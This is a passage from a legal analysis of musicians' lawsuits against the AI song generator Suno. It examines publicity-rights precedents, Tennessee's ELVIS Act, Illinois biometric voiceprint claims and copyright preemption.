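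A celebrity advertisement can also be lawful. Stereogum joked that everyone hates Suno "except Mary J. Blige for some reason", which suggests that her association with the company is voluntary. If she agreed to appear in a Suno advertisement, she could not complain that it used her identity without consent. Other musicians could cite the advertisement as evidence that a famous name has promotional value to Suno, but it would not show that Suno had used their names to promote itself.

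### *Midler*, *Waits* and *White*

The plaintiffs rely on three Ninth Circuit decisions that arose from advertisements. In 1985, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a television commercial, but her manager refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record. The agency had a licence for the song, and the commercial used neither Midler's name nor her picture.

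In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the Ninth Circuit reversed a trial judge's ruling for Ford and its advertising agency. It held that deliberately imitating a widely known, distinctive professional singing voice to sell a product was unlawful under California's common law. Midler's claim under the state's publicity statute failed because the commercial used the voice of another singer, Ula Hedwig. The distinction between the statute and the common law still matters for AI because a generated voice may contain no recording of the singer it resembles.

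Frito-Lay's agency made a similar choice in 1988 when it wanted a radio commercial for Doritos inspired by Tom Waits's song "Step Right Up". Waits had a policy of never doing commercials. The agency hired Stephen Carter, a Texas musician who performed Waits's songs and could imitate his gravelly voice. A jury found that the company and the agency had misappropriated Waits's voice, and in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992) the Ninth Circuit upheld that finding.

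The defendants argued that the jury might have punished them for copying Waits's style, which anyone is free to copy. The appeals court rejected this argument because the trial judge had told jurors to find for Waits only if the imitation was good enough to make people familiar with his voice believe he was singing. Most of the Suno demonstrations fall short of that standard. The voice in "Paper Bell," for example, might remind a listener of Isbell without making them believe that he sang it.

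*White v. Samsung* (1992) is more useful to the plaintiffs because it requires a less convincing imitation. Samsung ran a magazine advertisement, set in the future, showing a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*. Nobody would have mistaken the robot for Vanna White, who turned the letters on the show. The Ninth Circuit still held that she could pursue a common-law claim, reasoning that the details together identified her.

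The plaintiffs compare Suno's combination of song, description and picture with Samsung's combination of wig, gown and board. The comparison works well for some examples. An altered spelling of Bruno Mars's name produced "24K Trouble", whose title recalls his hit "24K Magic", and a picture of a golden man on a dance floor. Snoop Dogg's name produced laid-back West Coast rap called "Blue Bandana", with a fancy car and a palm tree. The comparison works less well for Forsyth, because a smoky room and a swampy blues shuffle would suit hundreds of musicians.

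They also overstate *White* when they write that the court found Samsung had exploited White's identity. The court ruled only that the trial judge should not have thrown out the claim before a jury could consider it. One of the three judges dissented, arguing that the advertisement depicted White's role on a television show and not White herself. Suno could make a similar argument about Calle, since a saxophone and palm trees may depict Latin jazz in Florida and not any one person who plays it.

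For their claim under Michigan law, the plaintiffs cite another decision that takes a broad view of identity. In 1983 the Sixth Circuit ruled for the television host Johnny Carson against a company that rented "Here's Johnny" portable toilets, even though the company had not used his full name or picture. The plaintiffs say that typing "MC Hammer" into Suno produced a song called "Hammer Time", which is Hammer's catchphrase. They note that the insurer GEICO aired a commercial in 2026 featuring Hammer and the phrase, which suggests that he can still charge for it.

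### How a song generator differs from an advertisement

In *Midler* and *Waits*, an advertiser chose one performer, hired an imitator and broadcast the result to sell something else. With Suno, the user chooses the performer and wants the imitation itself, and nobody else hears it unless the user shares it. The plaintiffs acknowledge this difference, writing that conventional advertising "pushes" an identity into the market while Suno lets customers "pull" it out by name. They argue that this makes the appropriation more efficient without making it any less commercial.

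Publicity law already covers some products that customers request. If a shop printed any singer's face on a T-shirt while the customer waited, most courts would readily find a commercial use. The shop would be earning money from the singer's likeness, even though the customer named the singer and the shop didn't advertise any. Suno would be in a similar position if its product reliably returned an unmistakable imitation of any singer a customer named.

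Suno's product is different from the T-shirt if the result is only in the same genre as the artist's work. A guitar teacher who charges for a lesson "in the style of Buddy Guy" is also selling a service that the customer requested using an artist's name, but few people would say that the teacher has taken Guy's identity. Klein reports Suno's argument that the First Amendment protects such uses of an artist's name, but the teacher example also raises the prior question of whether publicity law applies at all. The more closely a song resembles the performer, the more it is like the T-shirt.

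Intent is also harder to prove against Suno. The telephone call to Midler's manager showed that the agency knew whose voice it wanted, whereas Suno's engineers probably never thought about Forsyth. The plaintiffs' closest evidence is the name filter, which shows that Suno knows customers type artists' names. They argue that Suno replaced its old refusal message with genre tags because it wanted to keep those customers. Suno can say that the tags give customers music without imitating anyone.

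The plaintiffs connect the case back to advertising with a demonstration involving The Chicks, who have since joined the suit. The plaintiffs typed the band's name into Suno, generated a song called "Feather Count" and saved its vocals with Suno's Voices feature. They then had those vocals sing the well-known Ford slogan "Have you driven a Ford lately" and a jingle for the chicken chain Popeyes.

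If Ford broadcast the first result and listeners took the singers for The Chicks, the band would have a claim against Ford much like Midler's. Suno's liability would be less clear, because it would have supplied the voice, as Hedwig did, and Midler sued Ford and the agency but not Hedwig. The demonstration shows what a customer could do with Suno, but the plaintiffs have to establish that Suno itself used the band's identity.

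### *Lehrman v. Lovo*

The case against Lovo, a voice-over company, involves cloned voices rather than hired imitators. In 2019 and 2020, people who turned out to work for Lovo contacted the voice actors Linnea Sage and Paul Lehrman through the freelance website Fiverr. They told Sage that her recordings were test scripts for radio advertisements, and they told Lehrman that his were for academic research. Sage received $400 and Lehrman received $1,200. The actors later discovered that Lovo was selling clones of their voices under the names Sally Coleman and Kyle Snow. Customers could type any text and have either clone read it aloud.

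In July 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken decided which of the actors' claims could continue, assuming their allegations were true. He allowed the claim under New York's Civil Rights Law, rejecting Lovo's argument that the statute protects a person's voice but not a digital clone of it. The Isbell plaintiffs also cite his finding that Lovo's use of the voices in online tutorials and investor presentations could count as both advertising and trade. He also allowed the claims for breach of contract and under New York's consumer protection statutes.

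The copyright claims were less successful, and the judge treated each kind of copying separately. Section 114(b) barred the claim over the clones' output. The claim over training failed because the actors had not explained how the process infringed their recordings, but the judge let them try again. He allowed the claim over Lovo's alleged use of Sage's actual recordings beyond what she had agreed to.

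Lovo's customers heard the actors' voices without seeing their real names. Suno's users type musicians' names but may not hear those musicians' voices in the output. *Lovo* would therefore be most useful to a musician who could show that Suno had produced a recognisable copy of his voice.

The decision also undermines any argument that publicity law applies only to finished advertisements. Lovo's customers requested speech from a product, as Suno's customers request songs, and the judge allowed the claim to proceed. He did not have to decide whether providing the voices to customers would have supported the claim without the tutorials and presentations. Suno could argue that the claim proceeded because of those promotional uses.

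A later lawsuit against Google also concerns a voice that isn't identified by name. Loeb & Loeb's *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026) explains that Greene sued in a California state court over the default male host of NotebookLM, a Google product that turns documents into spoken discussions. He alleges that the host has his sound, tone, cadence and mannerisms, and that Google used "stolen copies" of his voice to develop the product. He argues that, whatever technical method Google used, it deliberately made the resemblance close enough for ordinary listeners to believe the voice was his.

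One of Greene's four claims is under California's publicity statute. He may have alleged actual copies of his voice as well as a resemblance because the Ninth Circuit held in *Midler* that the statute did not cover an imitation. Isbell's fellow plaintiffs avoid that difficulty by using the common law and emphasising names. Greene's case also differs because every NotebookLM user hears the disputed voice by default, while the resemblance in Suno's output varies by prompt and song.

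### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Some states have begun to regulate AI imitations specifically. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, defines a voice as a sound readily identifiable and attributable to a particular person, whether the actual voice or a simulation. This definition removes the doubt about whether imitations count, which defeated Midler's statutory claim in California.

The Act prohibits three kinds of conduct. A company may not knowingly use a person's name, photograph, voice or likeness to advertise or sell something without consent. It may not make a person's voice or likeness available to the public if it knows the person has not authorised the use. It also may not supply a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation.

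For a song that sounds unmistakably like Presley, the ban on making a voice available is probably the best fit. The plaintiffs would have to show that Suno knew the use was unauthorised, but not that the song advertised anything. Suno can hardly have believed that the Presley estate had licensed his voice, but it may argue that it doesn't know what is in each of the millions of songs its system generates. A list of songs from the estate's lawyers would weaken that argument, at least for the songs on the list.

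The ban on tools would matter more to Suno's business, because liability could extend to the system itself and not just to individual songs. The ban's reach depends largely on what counts as the tool. Walker (2026), in *The Sound of AI*, distinguishes generative music platforms from voice-cloning technologies. Suno as a whole is a generative music platform, but its Voices feature is closer to voice cloning, because its function is to store and reuse a voice.

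Suno designed Voices for customers to use with their own voices, and asks them to consent to the processing of their voice data. The plaintiffs found that a customer can instead save a generated voice, as they did with the Chicks-like vocals. A court that considered the feature separately would have to decide whether saving generated voices was its main function or a misuse of it. The answer might depend on how many of the saved voices are the customers' own.

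Isbell lives in Tennessee but makes little use of these provisions. He and his co-plaintiffs base their Tennessee count on the general ban on using someone's name, photograph, voice or likeness for commercial or advertising purposes, and on the common law. They mention the ban on tools mainly because it would require extra proof about purpose and knowledge. The Presley plaintiffs rely on the Act more fully, as Hetzscholdt describes, so their case may better test what the Act means for a music generator.

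### Illinois, New York and the federal NO FAKES bill

Illinois amended its publicity statute, effective January 2025, to cover digital replicas. The statute now forbids anyone to distribute a recording knowing that it contains an unauthorised replica of a person's voice or likeness. The replica must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that it is that person. The amendment also covers anyone who helps someone else break this rule after learning of the violation. If a Suno user uploaded a convincing fake Buddy Guy song and Suno kept hosting it after Guy complained, Guy could invoke the amendment against Suno.

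The Isbell plaintiffs base their Illinois claim on the older, general part of the statute, which fits their emphasis on names. They therefore do not have to prove that each song would fool a listener, but they still face the dispute over whether Suno or its customer uses the name.

New York's replica provision protects performers who lived in the state when they died. As the plaintiffs quote it, the law covers the use of a replica of a dead performer in an audiovisual work, a sound recording or a live musical performance, if the user knows the replica is unauthorised. An earlier version covered only scripted audiovisual works and live performances. One of the plaintiffs' class definitions still follows the earlier wording and does not mention sound recordings, which are what Suno produces.

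The NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the United States a right over highly realistic digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. Members of both parties introduced the bill in Congress in 2024 and reintroduced a revised version in April 2025. Like Tennessee's law, it would apply to products as well as recordings. The revised version covers products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of specific people, products with little other commercial use, and products promoted for that purpose. Tutorials on imitating Justin Bieber could be evidence of such promotion if his lawyers could connect them to Suno.

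The bill would override newer state laws on digital replicas but preserve those that existed by 2 January 2025, including the Tennessee and Illinois provisions. It does not appear to have become law. Isbell in August 2026 and the Presley plaintiffs in November both based their identity claims on state law. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

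## The Illinois claim over voiceprints

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act regulates what a company collects and stores, while a right of publicity claim usually depends on what the public sees or hears. A singer could therefore win under the Illinois law even if Suno never produced a song that sounded like her. She would have to prove that Suno stored her voiceprint and that the violation happened mainly in Illinois. The plaintiffs' allegations are weak on both points.

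### What the Act requires

Illinois passed the Act in 2008. It protects "biometric identifiers", which are retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before a company collects one of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long. It must also get a written release. It must publish a policy on how long it keeps the data and when it destroys them. It may not sell the data or otherwise profit from them, and it needs consent or a legal reason to disclose them. It must protect them at least as well as its other confidential information.

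Isbell and his co-plaintiffs allege in their *Class Action Complaint* that Suno gave no notice, obtained no consent and published no retention policy. They say the violation was "complete the moment Suno extracted and stored" measurements of the singers' voices, before it trained a model, sold a subscription or received a prompt. They also allege that each later use of the measurements, including training each new version of its model, was a further violation.

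Illinois law supports one part of the plaintiffs' theory, that they need not show any harm beyond the violation. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a theme park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the family could sue without showing that the park had misused the print or that the boy had lost anything. By the same reasoning, if Suno had recorded a Chicago singer's voiceprint and deleted it the next morning, she could still sue, whether or not name prompts work.

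The plaintiffs' claim that Suno profited from the voiceprints by using them to build its product is harder to sustain. In February 2024, a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a similar claim that Natalie Delgado, a Facebook user, had brought against Meta over her voice. According to Biometric Update's *Takeaways from recent Meta BIPA decision*, Delgado had alleged only that Meta used biometric data to improve its technology, which made its products more valuable. The judge read the Act as prohibiting transactions in the data themselves, though she let Delgado amend the claim. Suno can argue that it sells songs rather than voiceprints.

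### Audio tokens and speaker embeddings

The plaintiffs say the voiceprints are the audio tokens Suno's codec makes from each recording. According to them, the tokens capture a singer's pitch contours, breath, timing and formants (the resonances of the vocal tract). They add that voice verification works by storing such data under a name, and cite Wells Fargo, which lets customers confirm their identity over the phone by speaking.

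But voice verification uses a different kind of data. A neural network turns a clip of speech into a single list of numbers called a speaker embedding. Engineers train the network on many recordings of many people, so that two clips of the same person produce similar lists even if the words differ. When a customer enrols, the bank stores an embedding $u$. When someone calls later claiming to be that customer, the bank computes a new embedding $v$ and measures how closely the two agree:

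$$s(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The bank accepts the caller if the score is above a threshold, say 0.7. Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose they had only two and the customer's was (0.8, 0.6). A later call from the same customer might produce (0.6, 0.8), which scores 0.96 and passes. A stranger whose voice produced (0.8, −0.6) would score 0.28 and fail.

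A speaker embedding is useful because it discards the words, melody and background noise, all of which a codec must keep to reproduce the recording.

| | Token sequence | Speaker embedding |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | A stretch of sound, including the instruments | A voice |
| Size for a three-minute song | 36,000 tokens at MusicGen's rate | One list, often of a few hundred numbers |
| Same singer, different song | Mostly different tokens | A similar list |
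| Can software rebuild the recording from it? | Yes, approximately | No |
| Can it identify the singer by direct comparison? | Not reliably | Yes |

Someone could still identify a singer by decoding tokens into sound and running speaker recognition software on the result, but the same is true of an MP3 file. If that made tokens voiceprints, a streaming service that stores songs under singers' names would hold millions of voiceprints. The names do not help the plaintiffs, because a label lets Suno identify the singer without measuring the voice.

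The transformer, the part of Suno's system that learns from the tokens and text, may be a better candidate. If it has learned to connect a singer's name with her voice, its weights contain something closer to a voiceprint than the tokens do. But that connection would form during training, and the plaintiffs say the violation was complete before then. They could rely instead on their allegation that training was a further violation, but they would then have to prove what the model learned.

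Discovery could also reveal a simpler violation. If Suno ran speaker recognition software over its recordings to sort or label them, it would have created embeddings that fit almost any definition of a voiceprint. The plaintiffs do not specifically allege that Suno used such software.

### What courts have said about voiceprints

The Act does not define "voiceprint", but its wording suggests that it covers voiceprints even if a company never uses them to identify anybody. The Act limits a second category, "biometric information", to data based on an identifier and "used to identify an individual", but it sets no such condition for identifiers themselves, which include voiceprints. Suno would therefore have a weak defence if it argued only that it never tried to recognise singers.

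Courts have more often asked whether the data could identify someone. In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a case about face templates made from photographs, a federal judge in Chicago described every item on the Act's list as a set of biological measurements that can be used to identify a person. The Act excludes photographs, but the judge held that a scan made from a photograph could still count. The plaintiffs can similarly argue that measurements taken from a published recording may be a voiceprint even though the recording itself is not.

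In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit also required that the data be able to identify someone. Zellmer did not use Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photographs of him. The court ruled against him because the numerical "face signatures" Meta made from those photographs could not identify him.

Whether a company has people's names can matter under this test. In *Daichendt v. CVS*, customers sued over software that checked their passport photographs. A federal judge in Chicago first dismissed their claim because they had not alleged that CVS could connect the face scans to their identities. The customers then added that they had entered their names and contact details at the store, and in 2023 the judge let the case continue. Isbell and his co-plaintiffs can use this ruling if Suno kept performers' names with its recordings. Suno can answer that CVS allegedly had a face scan to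 attach to each name, while Suno had only an encoded song.

More recently, a federal judge in Chicago dismissed a case about a photo-sharing service used at Northwestern University events. Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (2026) reports that the plaintiff had not adequately alleged that the service collected biometric identifiers or information. Plaintiffs can therefore lose on this point before discovery.

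*Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022) is probably the most helpful voice case for the plaintiffs. A customer sued over an AI system that took drive-through orders. McDonald's argued that the system worked out what people were saying, not who they were, but the judge found it plausible that the system had collected a voiceprint by mechanically measuring features of the customer's voice. Suno's codec also processes voices for a purpose other than identification. However, the judge ruled at the pleading stage and did not decide what the McDonald's system stored.

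Meta tried a similar defence in *Natalie Delgado v. Meta Platforms* (2024), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. It argued that Delgado had plausibly alleged the collection of a "voice recording" but not a "voiceprint". The judge dismissed her claims about profit and data security but let her other biometric claims proceed.

Other voice cases concern products designed to recognise speakers. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025) describes how users of Amazon's Alexa Voice ID read several phrases aloud so the assistant can learn their voices. In November 2025 a federal judge in Chicago certified a class of about 1.2 million Illinois users, according to Loevy's *Rogers v Amazon Complaint* (2026). Certification lets them sue together but does not establish that Amazon broke the law.

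People who had phoned the financial company John Hancock sued Amazon because its call service used technology from the company Pindrop to "voiceprint" them. The federal district court in Delaware let that claim past a motion to dismiss but rejected it at summary judgment. Isbell's co-plaintiffs could likewise survive Suno's next motion and still lose once a judge sees the evidence.

The plaintiffs also have to satisfy their own definition of a voiceprint, which is a representation of a voice's unique characteristics that "can be used to identify that person". Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026), from a related suit against the voice AI company ElevenLabs, calls it a "mathematical signature" of features unique to a voice. A speaker embedding fits both descriptions, but a token sequence fits neither well because it changes with every note and drumbeat.

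### The consent screen

Before users can save their own voices with Suno's Voices feature, they must accept a consent screen. According to the *Class Action Complaint*, Suno uses this screen to warn them that the data involved "may be considered biometric information under certain laws". The plaintiffs argue that the screen proves Suno knew it needed consent to process voices, and they say it did not ask the musicians whose recordings it trained on.

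The screen is good evidence that Suno knew about biometric laws, but weaker evidence that it thought they covered training. Its wording is cautious, and companies often seek consent that the law may not require. The Voices feature also probably needs a representation of the voice that is stable from song to song. Suno could reasonably have treated that representation as biometric while regarding tokens as compressed audio.

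The plaintiffs captured the screen on 21 April 2026, after Suno had released v4.5, v5 and v5.5, so it does not show what Suno believed when it trained those models. David Woulard's lawsuit may be better evidence of Suno's knowledge for later models. In October 2025, five months before Suno released v5.5 and almost a year before v6, Woulard and other musicians accused it of taking their voiceprints. The accusation does not establish that the law applied, but Suno could hardly say afterwards that nobody had raised the issue.

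The Act also covers negligent violations, so the plaintiffs do not need to prove knowledge to win. Proving it would mainly affect how much Suno has to pay.

Loevy, the firm behind the ElevenLabs suit, makes a similar argument against Google. Its *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026) cites Google's consumer voice-cloning products as evidence that Google could have complied. Amazon's position is more awkward because, according to Loevy, its documentation uses the word "voiceprint" for what some of its voice products extract. However, one of those products is a speaker search tool, so the word describes what that tool is for.

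### Suno's conduct and the Illinois singers

Illinois statutes generally apply outside the state only if the legislature says so, and the biometric Act has no such provision. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Avery v. State Farm* (2005) that the circumstances behind a claim must occur "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. Courts look at all the circumstances, so a company acting from another state can break Illinois law if enough of the relevant events happen in Illinois.

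The plaintiffs say this requirement is met because the singers live in Illinois, made many of their recordings there and were injured there. They add that Suno sells subscriptions to Illinois residents and, they believe, tracks usage by ZIP code. But their reason for suing in Massachusetts works against them here, as it does in their New York publicity claim. They write that Suno directed "every act challenged in this Complaint" from its Massachusetts headquarters, and Suno is likely to cite that statement against them.

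The plaintiffs' theory about when the violation occurred makes it even harder to tie the claim to Illinois. If the violation was complete once Suno stored the measurements, later sales to Illinois subscribers were not part of it. The remaining connections to Illinois are the singers' residence, their recording sessions and the loss of control over their data. The plaintiffs can also argue that Suno failed to notify them in Illinois, where they would have received the notice and decided whether to consent. That may be their strongest territorial argument, because the duty to notify concerns contact with the singer as well as what happens on a server.

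In the Woulard case, Suno has said that it develops and trains its models in Massachusetts, with possible activity in California or New York. It also pointed out that the musicians accuse it of collecting music from across the internet, not of singling out Illinois residents. Suno made these arguments to challenge the Chicago court's jurisdiction, but it could use the same facts to argue that the Act does not cover its conduct.

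Judges have reached different results when companies collected biometric data outside Illinois. In *Vance v. Google* (2024), two people sued Google for acquiring a dataset that contained their biometric data. Biometric Update's *Google's BIPA extraterritoriality dismissal provides key lessons* reports that the court dismissed the claims because the complaint did not sufficiently connect Google's conduct to Illinois. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that it had scraped photographs and built its database in New York. According to Inside Privacy's *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview AI*, the judge considered the issue too dependent on the facts to decide on a motion to dismiss. She noted the alleged effects on Illinois residents and Clearview's contracts with hundreds of Illinois organisations.

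Suno, like Clearview, has customers in Illinois. But Clearview's customers paid to identify people from their faces, so they used the biometric data directly, while Suno's customers receive songs. Suno's subscriptions would be stronger evidence if the plaintiffs could prove that the model uses singers' voiceprints to make those songs.

Suno cannot contest jurisdiction if it is sued in Massachusetts, its home state, but it can still argue that the Illinois Act does not cover what it did there. In Chicago, Judge Thomas Durkin dismissed a biometric suit by two Illinois residents against Wemagine.AI, the Canadian maker of an app that turns faces into cartoons, because he lacked jurisdiction over the company. Law Street Media's *Biometric Privacy Class Action Against Canadian Wemagine.AI Rejected for Second Time* reports that the dismissal was final.

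A more basic problem was that none of the four original plaintiffs lives in Illinois, while their proposed biometric class consists of living musicians who reside there. Houghton reports that at least one of the plaintiffs added in November is from Illinois but does not identify the musician. That person must also have sung or spoken on the recordings, since an instrumentalist's playing is not a voiceprint. The original complaint cites Buddy Guy and Jon Langford, both based in Chicago, as examples, but they were not plaintiffs.

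### Other suits over AI and voiceprints

Independent musicians have brought biometric claims in Chicago against Suno, Udio and Google. Matthew Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern University, calls such claims novel and says they could avoid the fair use defence, according to the ABA Journal article *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law*. No court is reported to have decided whether training a music model creates voiceprints.

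In the case against Suno, Woulard and his co-plaintiffs use an even broader theory than Isbell's. According to Suno, they count "recorded music or distinctive vocal tags" as biometric identifiers. A vocal tag is a producer's audio signature, like CashMoneyAP's. Treating a recording or a tag as a voiceprint skips the measurement that courts have looked for, so Isbell's focus on tokens is an improvement.

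Uncharted Labs (2026), the company behind Udio, asked a judge in February to dismiss the musicians' case for lack of jurisdiction. Google (2026) filed its own motion to dismiss in June. No ruling on either motion has been reported.

In May 2026, journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators, including the Chicago broadcaster Carol Marin, sued technology companies over voices used to train AI. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* lists Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, ElevenLabs, Adobe and Samsung among the defendants. The plaintiffs in the Nvidia case accuse the company of taking voiceprints from public recordings and distributing models built with them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026).

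These cases may produce the first ruling on whether training a voice model creates voiceprints, but it might not apply to Suno. Many systems that clone speech use a speaker embedding to keep the voice consistent while the words change. If ElevenLabs stores one for each narrator, a court could find that those embeddings are voiceprints without deciding whether tokens from a song, where the singer is mixed with drums and guitars, are voiceprints too.

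## Whether copyright law displaces the identity claims

Even if Isbell and his co-plaintiffs prove everything they allege about names and voices, the Copyright Act could defeat those claims. The Act displaces state laws that duplicate or interfere with it, which lawyers call preemption. Suno raised preemption in its November motion, and Judge Kelley is not reported to have ruled on it. If she accepts the argument in full, she could end the publicity claims before the plaintiffs see any of Suno's training data.

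### Section 301 and implied preemption

Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces a state-law claim that meets two conditions. The claim must concern a work that is fixed in a lasting form and is of a kind that copyright covers, such as a song, recording or photograph. It must also enforce a right equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy, adapt or distribute the work.

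If Georgia passed a law requiring anyone who copied a recording to pay the singer, Section 301 would displace it, because a recording is a copyrightable work and copyright already governs who may copy it. A Georgia law against falsely claiming that a singer endorses a brand of beer would survive, because a brewery could break it without copying anything.

Most state claims require proof of something that copyright infringement does not, and courts ask whether that extra element makes the claim different in kind. A breach of confidence usually does, but an intent to copy usually doesn't, because the wrong is still copying. In 1976 a House committee wrote that state publicity rights would survive if they contained elements "different in kind from copyright infringement", such as an invasion of personal rights. Both sides can quote that sentence because the committee named the right of publicity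 but attached a condition.

Section 301 can displace a state claim even where copyright law does not prohibit what the defendant did. Otherwise a state could give publishers a right that Congress withheld, such as a right over the facts in their books. Imitating a recording does not infringe its copyright, as Suno (2025) argued in Justice's case, but Suno can still argue that copyright law stops the states from forbidding imitations.

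Implied preemption displaces a state law that obstructs a choice Congress made, even if section 301 does not apply. It is often hard to tell what Congress chose. In *Goldstein v. California* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld convictions under a state law against pirated tapes, because Congress had left older recordings for the states to regulate. In *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft* (1989), it struck down a Florida law against copying boat hulls with moulds, because patent law leaves unpatented designs free for anyone to copy. Suno needs a court to find that the imitation of musicians is closer to something Congress left free for anyone to copy than to something it left for the states to regulate.

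### Suno's argument and the plaintiffs' three answers

Suno argues that Congress chose not to protect artistic style, according to Klein, and that suits like Isbell's would create "a shadow state law IP regime" overlapping copyright. A similar argument succeeded in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), which Google cites in its motion to dismiss the Chicago musicians' suit over its music generator. The social network X had sued Bright Data for scraping its users' posts. Judge Alsup held that copyright law displaced X's state-law claims because X was in effect building a private copyright system. But X wanted control over posts other people wrote, whereas Isbell is asserting a right in his own name.

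The plaintiffs expected the argument. In their *Class Action Complaint* they give three answers and say that any one of them is enough:

- A person's identity is not a work of authorship, however Suno obtained it.
- The identity right and the copyright in a recording have different owners or fall under different licences, so the two rights cannot be equivalent.
- Publicity law protects persons and not works, a state interest that Congress expressly preserved.

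Only the answer about identity seems strong enough to succeed on its own. The answer about separate ownership has not worked for other performers, some of whom lost even though a label owned the recording. The answer about state interests relies on a part of section 301 that preserves state rights over subject matter outside copyright, so it assumes that identity is outside copyright, which the parties dispute. It may be more useful against implied preemption, because courts applying that doctrine consider what interest the state is protecting.

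### Performers whose claims survived

Bette Midler's claim survived because Ford had used an imitation of her voice and she claimed no right in the song. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that a voice is not fixed. It had to distinguish its own 1970 ruling against Nancy Sinatra, who had sued Goodyear over tyre commercials that used "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'" with other singers. Goodyear had licensed the song from its publisher, and Sinatra's argument that the public identified the song with her came close to claiming the song itself.

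In *Waits v. Frito-Lay*, the Ninth Circuit rejected the defendants' argument that *Bonito Boats* had undermined *Midler*. The jury had decided questions that would not matter in a copyright case, namely whether Tom Waits's voice was distinctive and widely known, and whether the defendants had deliberately imitated the voice and not just his style.

In *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), the clothing company had bought a photograph of surfers at a 1965 contest in Hawaii, printed it in its catalogue with their names, and sold T-shirts like the ones they were wearing. The Ninth Circuit let the surfers sue because their claim concerned their names and likenesses, even though the photograph could be copyrighted.

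*Brown v. Ames* (2000) resembles Guy Forsyth's situation because it involved blues musicians and Texas law. A producer and a record company had sold recordings under the musicians' names, sometimes with their pictures. The Fifth Circuit upheld a verdict for the musicians, reasoning that copyright does not cover a name or a likeness. The defendants had no valid licence for the music, so the verdict did not stop a copyright owner from selling its own recordings.

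*Toney v. L'Oréal* (2005) concerned the Illinois publicity statute that Isbell's suit invokes. June Toney had let a hair-care brand use her photograph on its packaging for a limited time, and the brand's later owners kept using it after that time ended. The Seventh Circuit held that her identity was neither authored nor fixed, and that the statute's requirement of a commercial purpose distinguished her claim from one for copying.

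### Performers whose claims failed

Debra Laws recorded "Very Special" for Elektra, which owned the recording. Sony later obtained a licence to sample it in Jennifer Lopez's "All I Have". Laws sued over the use of her voice, and in *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006) the Ninth Circuit held that copyright law displaced her claim. Sony had used the recording itself, with its owner's permission, rather than an imitation of her voice.

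The same court ruled against two former college basketball players in *Maloney v. T3Media* (2017). T3Media's website sold copies of photographs from the NCAA's archive for personal use, including pictures of the players' team. The court distinguished selling a photograph from using the pictured person's likeness on merchandise or in an advertisement.

Curtis Jackson, the rapper 50 Cent, lost a case over the use of his voice and stage name. In 2015 his rival William Roberts, known as Rick Ross, released a free mixtape to promote a forthcoming album. One track sampled Jackson's voice from "In Da Club" and had his stage name in its title. In *Jackson v. Roberts* (2020), also known as *In re Jackson*, the Second Circuit held that copyright law displaced the claim under either doctrine. The court saw no substantial state interest in the claim distinct from the interests copyright serves. Roberts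 had not, for example, suggested that Jackson endorsed him.

The most recent loss came on 28 July 2026, when a federal court in Los Angeles dismissed a claim by a model named Delacruz (Tushnet 2026, *Court finds ROP claim preempted where model initially consented*). Delacruz had posed for a swimwear campaign for the rapper Megan Thee Stallion. She alleged that she had agreed to the use of the photographs only on social media. Roc Nation put them on billboards. The judge reasoned that Delacruz was objecting to wider distribution of photographs she had helped to make, rather than to the use of her likeness in an unrelated product or advertisement.

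### What separates the two lines

Performers have usually lost when the defendant only reused a work in which their identity already appeared, and usually won when the defendant imitated them or used their name or picture to sell something else. The most helpful version of this distinction for Isbell comes from *Melendez v. Sirius XM* (2022), in which a former member of Howard Stern's radio show sued over old episodes. The Second Circuit asked whether anyone had "extracted" the plaintiff's name or likeness so that it appeared independently of the original work. Isbell and his co-plaintiffs use the same word for what Suno did, but they mean storing features in a model, where nobody sees or hears them.

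*Toney* does not fit the pattern well. L'Oréal reused an advertising photograph that Toney had agreed to, much as Roc Nation reused Delacruz's. The Los Angeles judge declined to follow *Toney* because it conflicted with Ninth Circuit precedent. Tushnet, who would probably have let Delacruz's claim continue, argues that section 301 is poorly suited to these disputes and that courts confuse it with implied preemption. This confusion makes the outcome in a new court hard to predict.

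### *Greene v. Google*

The closest decision about an AI voice came five days before Delacruz lost, also in California. David Greene, the radio host who says Google copied his voice for NotebookLM, sued in state court, and Google moved the case to federal court on the ground that copyright law displaced his claims. *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records positions much like those in Isbell's case. Google said the claims were about copies of Greene's recordings, and Greene said they were about his voice.

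Judge Charles Breyer sent Greene's case against Google back to state court on 23 July (Vondran, 2026, *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court*). Loeb & Loeb report that he based the decision on the difference between the product's inputs and its outputs. Greene alleged that Google had trained on copies of his voice, but his claim was about a host who sounded like him, and the judge saw any copying as a means of producing that voice. He said *Laws* did not apply because a recording can contain the whole of a particular performance but not the whole of a voice. He also rejected Google's argument that *Midler* applied only to human imitators.

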